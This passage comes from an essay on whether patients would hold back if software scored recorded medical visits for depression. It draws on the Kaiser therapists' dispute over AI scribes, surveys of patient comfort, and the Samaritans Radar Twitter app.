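The strongest objections to recording come from therapists, who treat patients largely through conversation. Mental health workers at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California held a one-day strike over AI in March 2026. According to Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*, they worry that recording will make patients less comfortable discussing sensitive subjects and that transcripts of therapy could leak. A transcript preserves nearly an hour of conversation that a therapist might summarize in a few sentences.

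In The Markup's report that June, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker and union steward, said that recording a session changes the patient's demeanor. She also objected to how clinicians ask for consent. Patients often hear that the scribe will reduce their clinician's burnout and give the clinician more time with family, so they feel guilty about refusing. One anonymous patient feared that an employer or relatives could learn about intimate conversations with a therapist.

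Ligia Pacheco, another Kaiser social worker, ran into the problem as a patient. Her doctor told her the app would be on and didn't ask whether that was all right. Pacheco refused, and the doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable afterward. Kaiser's records might count this as a refusal that the doctor respected, even though Pacheco later changed doctors.

Kaiser says clinicians and patients can both decline to use the scribe, and that it records nobody without their knowledge and consent. It also says it keeps recordings for no more than 14 days and doesn't use patients' data to train AI models. Some of Kaiser's therapists like the tool. Lisa Whelan, a social worker at a Kaiser pain clinic, called its draft notes "pretty darn good", but wants the audio destroyed as soon as she finishes the note.

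The dispute is partly about jobs. The union wants a guarantee that technology will assist its members and not replace them, and therapists fear that Kaiser will use any time saved to increase their caseloads. They therefore have reasons to stress the risks, as Kaiser does to play them down. Neither side offers figures in these reports on how much patients hold back. But therapists hear directly from the people most likely to be affected, and their fears that patients will hold back match the NYU survey, in which about a third of patients expected to censor themselves about mental health. Both the dispute and the survey concern software that only writes notes.

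### Asking people about depression detection

The closest thing to a direct survey on passive depression screening is about social media. *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression* (Ford, Curlewis and colleagues, 2019) is a survey about software that would analyze posts for signs of depression, then show advertisements for mental health services to the users it identified. Mao and colleagues report that most respondents found the analysis intrusive and would not permit it. The British Psychological Society reports that respondents understood the possible benefits but thought privacy concerns outweighed them. They also worried about the stigma of a false result.

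People may have been more hostile because the survey coincided with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained millions of Facebook users' data without their consent. They might also trust a doctor, who has a duty of confidentiality and can offer treatment, more than a company selling advertisements. But people tell doctors things they would never post online, so they might mind the analysis more.

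There appears to be no published survey of what patients think about having their recorded visits scored for depression. The patients interviewed about suicide-risk software, described earlier, were mostly favorable, but that software analyzed their medical records rather than their conversations.

Surveys about note-taking can still give a rough idea of how patients would respond to analysis. A person who would hold back from a scribe that only writes notes would probably hold back at least as much if software were also assessing their mental health. The NYU figure of 35% may therefore understate how much patients would hold back if they were told about the analysis, and the 74.8% who were comfortable with a scribe may overstate how many would be comfortable with analysis. Some people will be exceptions, such as those who want help with depression and hope the software will raise the subject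 for them. The surveys don't measure how common such people are, or what patients do after discovering an analysis that nobody told them about.

### Samaritans Radar

A British charity's experience with a Twitter app gives some idea of how people react when they discover that software is searching their words for signs of distress. Samaritans, which runs a helpline for people in distress, launched Samaritans Radar on October 29, 2014, as a free app open to any Twitter user. Radar searched the posts of the accounts a user followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to", according to BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. When it found one, it emailed the user a link to the post and advice on offering support.

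Samaritans had good intentions for Radar. Friends miss posts, and some people who write about despair online hope someone will respond. Samaritans said it had consulted academic experts on the phrases and called Radar an "online safety net".

But Samaritans did not notify the people whose posts Radar searched or ask for their consent. A petition, *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, said Radar was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts by the day after the launch. Only about 3,000 people had signed up to receive alerts, according to How We Get To Next's *Together in Public*, so each subscriber led to the monitoring of hundreds of other people on average.

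Critics pointed out that a stalker or a bully could use the alerts to learn when someone was most vulnerable. They also expected people to stop talking. Responsible Data (2016) quotes a former Samaritans volunteer who asked how likely people would be to tweet about their mental health if they knew followers would get an alert each time. How We Get To Next reported that some people with mental health problems locked their accounts or left Twitter. Samaritans suspended Radar on November 7, nine days after the launch, then apologized, and closed it permanently the following March.

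We don't know how many people posted less because of Radar. Nobody seems to have counted, and the reports of people leaving came from a hashtag where critics gathered. *Understanding Public Attitudes Toward Researchers Using Social Media*, a study of research into the side effects of medicines, includes a similar remark. One participant said they would not have used social media if they had known researchers were searching their posts. A single comment can't show how common this reaction is, but the participant was considering research with a public benefit, not alerts to strangers.

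Depression screening in a clinic is easier to defend than Radar. The clinic's flag goes to a doctor, who must keep it confidential and can act on it, and a stalker can't sign up to receive it. A clinic can also ask each patient for permission, whereas Samaritans would have had to contact hundreds of thousands of people.

In other respects, screening in a clinic is harder to defend than Radar. Radar searched only public posts, and TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* explains that much of the argument was about whether that made them fair to use. A clinic can't argue that its data is public, because patients speak to doctors in confidence. Samaritans also announced Radar, so people found out within days and could object. A clinic could score visits for years before patients noticed, and they would then have many more conversations to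 feel uneasy about. Someone who leaves Twitter can lose a source of support, but a patient who stops seeing a doctor may also go without treatment for a bad knee or a more serious condition.

### Whether routine and explanation would help

Supporters of passive screening can reply that patients might get used to depression analysis, and the UC Davis survey offers some support. In 24% of comments about doctors typing during visits, patients said it didn't bother them because it was a normal part of the routine, and in another 21% they called it a necessary evil. But in 23% they complained about it, even though typing is already routine.

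Patients may also seem to accept a scribe because they have not noticed it. The Dutch patients said the scribe did not inhibit them, but most had been unaware of it. Patients who agree to a scribe may also have second thoughts. In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), a reader who had agreed to one wrote that "in hindsight I feel a little freaked out".

An article in Medical Economics promoting voice-based mental health screening reports that people rated their likelihood of recommending it at 4.24 out of 5. This suggests that people may like such screening when they use it openly, but it is poor evidence about software that runs in the background during an appointment about a knee problem.

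Explaining the analysis is more promising, though it could reassure patients or put them off. In *Patient Perspectives on Portal-Based Anxiety and Depression Screening in HIV Care*, patients said they would be more likely to complete an online depression questionnaire if they knew what would happen to the results. Without that information, they thought a diagnosis might go into their record without anyone on their care team reviewing it. But in the NYU study, more information made patients less willing to agree.

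These results are compatible, because the two groups learned about different things. The HIV patients wanted to hear that a clinician they trusted would read the result and act on it. The NYU patients heard about data storage and companies, and 59.2% of them did not want the scribe's vendor to have their data. An explanation reassures patients only if the facts it describes are reassuring. A clinician who can truthfully say "I'm the only one who sees the result, and we delete it within 30 days" gives a patient a reason to keep talking. A clinic whose vendor keeps recordings to develop new products would have to change its contract before it could honestly offer similar reassurance.

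Many patients also agree to further uses of a recording if someone asks. For *The ‘One in a Million’ study*, researchers asked 421 eligible patients at English general practices for permission to film their appointments. Of these, 334 (79.3%) agreed, and 300 of those who agreed also let other researchers use the recordings, subject to ethical approval for each use. This is good evidence that asking about reuse need not make most people refuse. It is weaker evidence about depression flags, because researchers who study a film don't normally send a judgment about the patient back to their doctor.

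Before relying on depression analysis, a clinic could test how patients respond to being told about it. It could randomly assign consenting patients to a scribe that only writes notes or to one that also checks for signs of depression, and tell each group exactly what its software does. After the visit, patients would say on an anonymous form whether they had withheld anything from the doctor, and the researchers would count how many returned for their next appointment. If the second group withheld more, the clinic could weigh that loss against the extra cases the software found.
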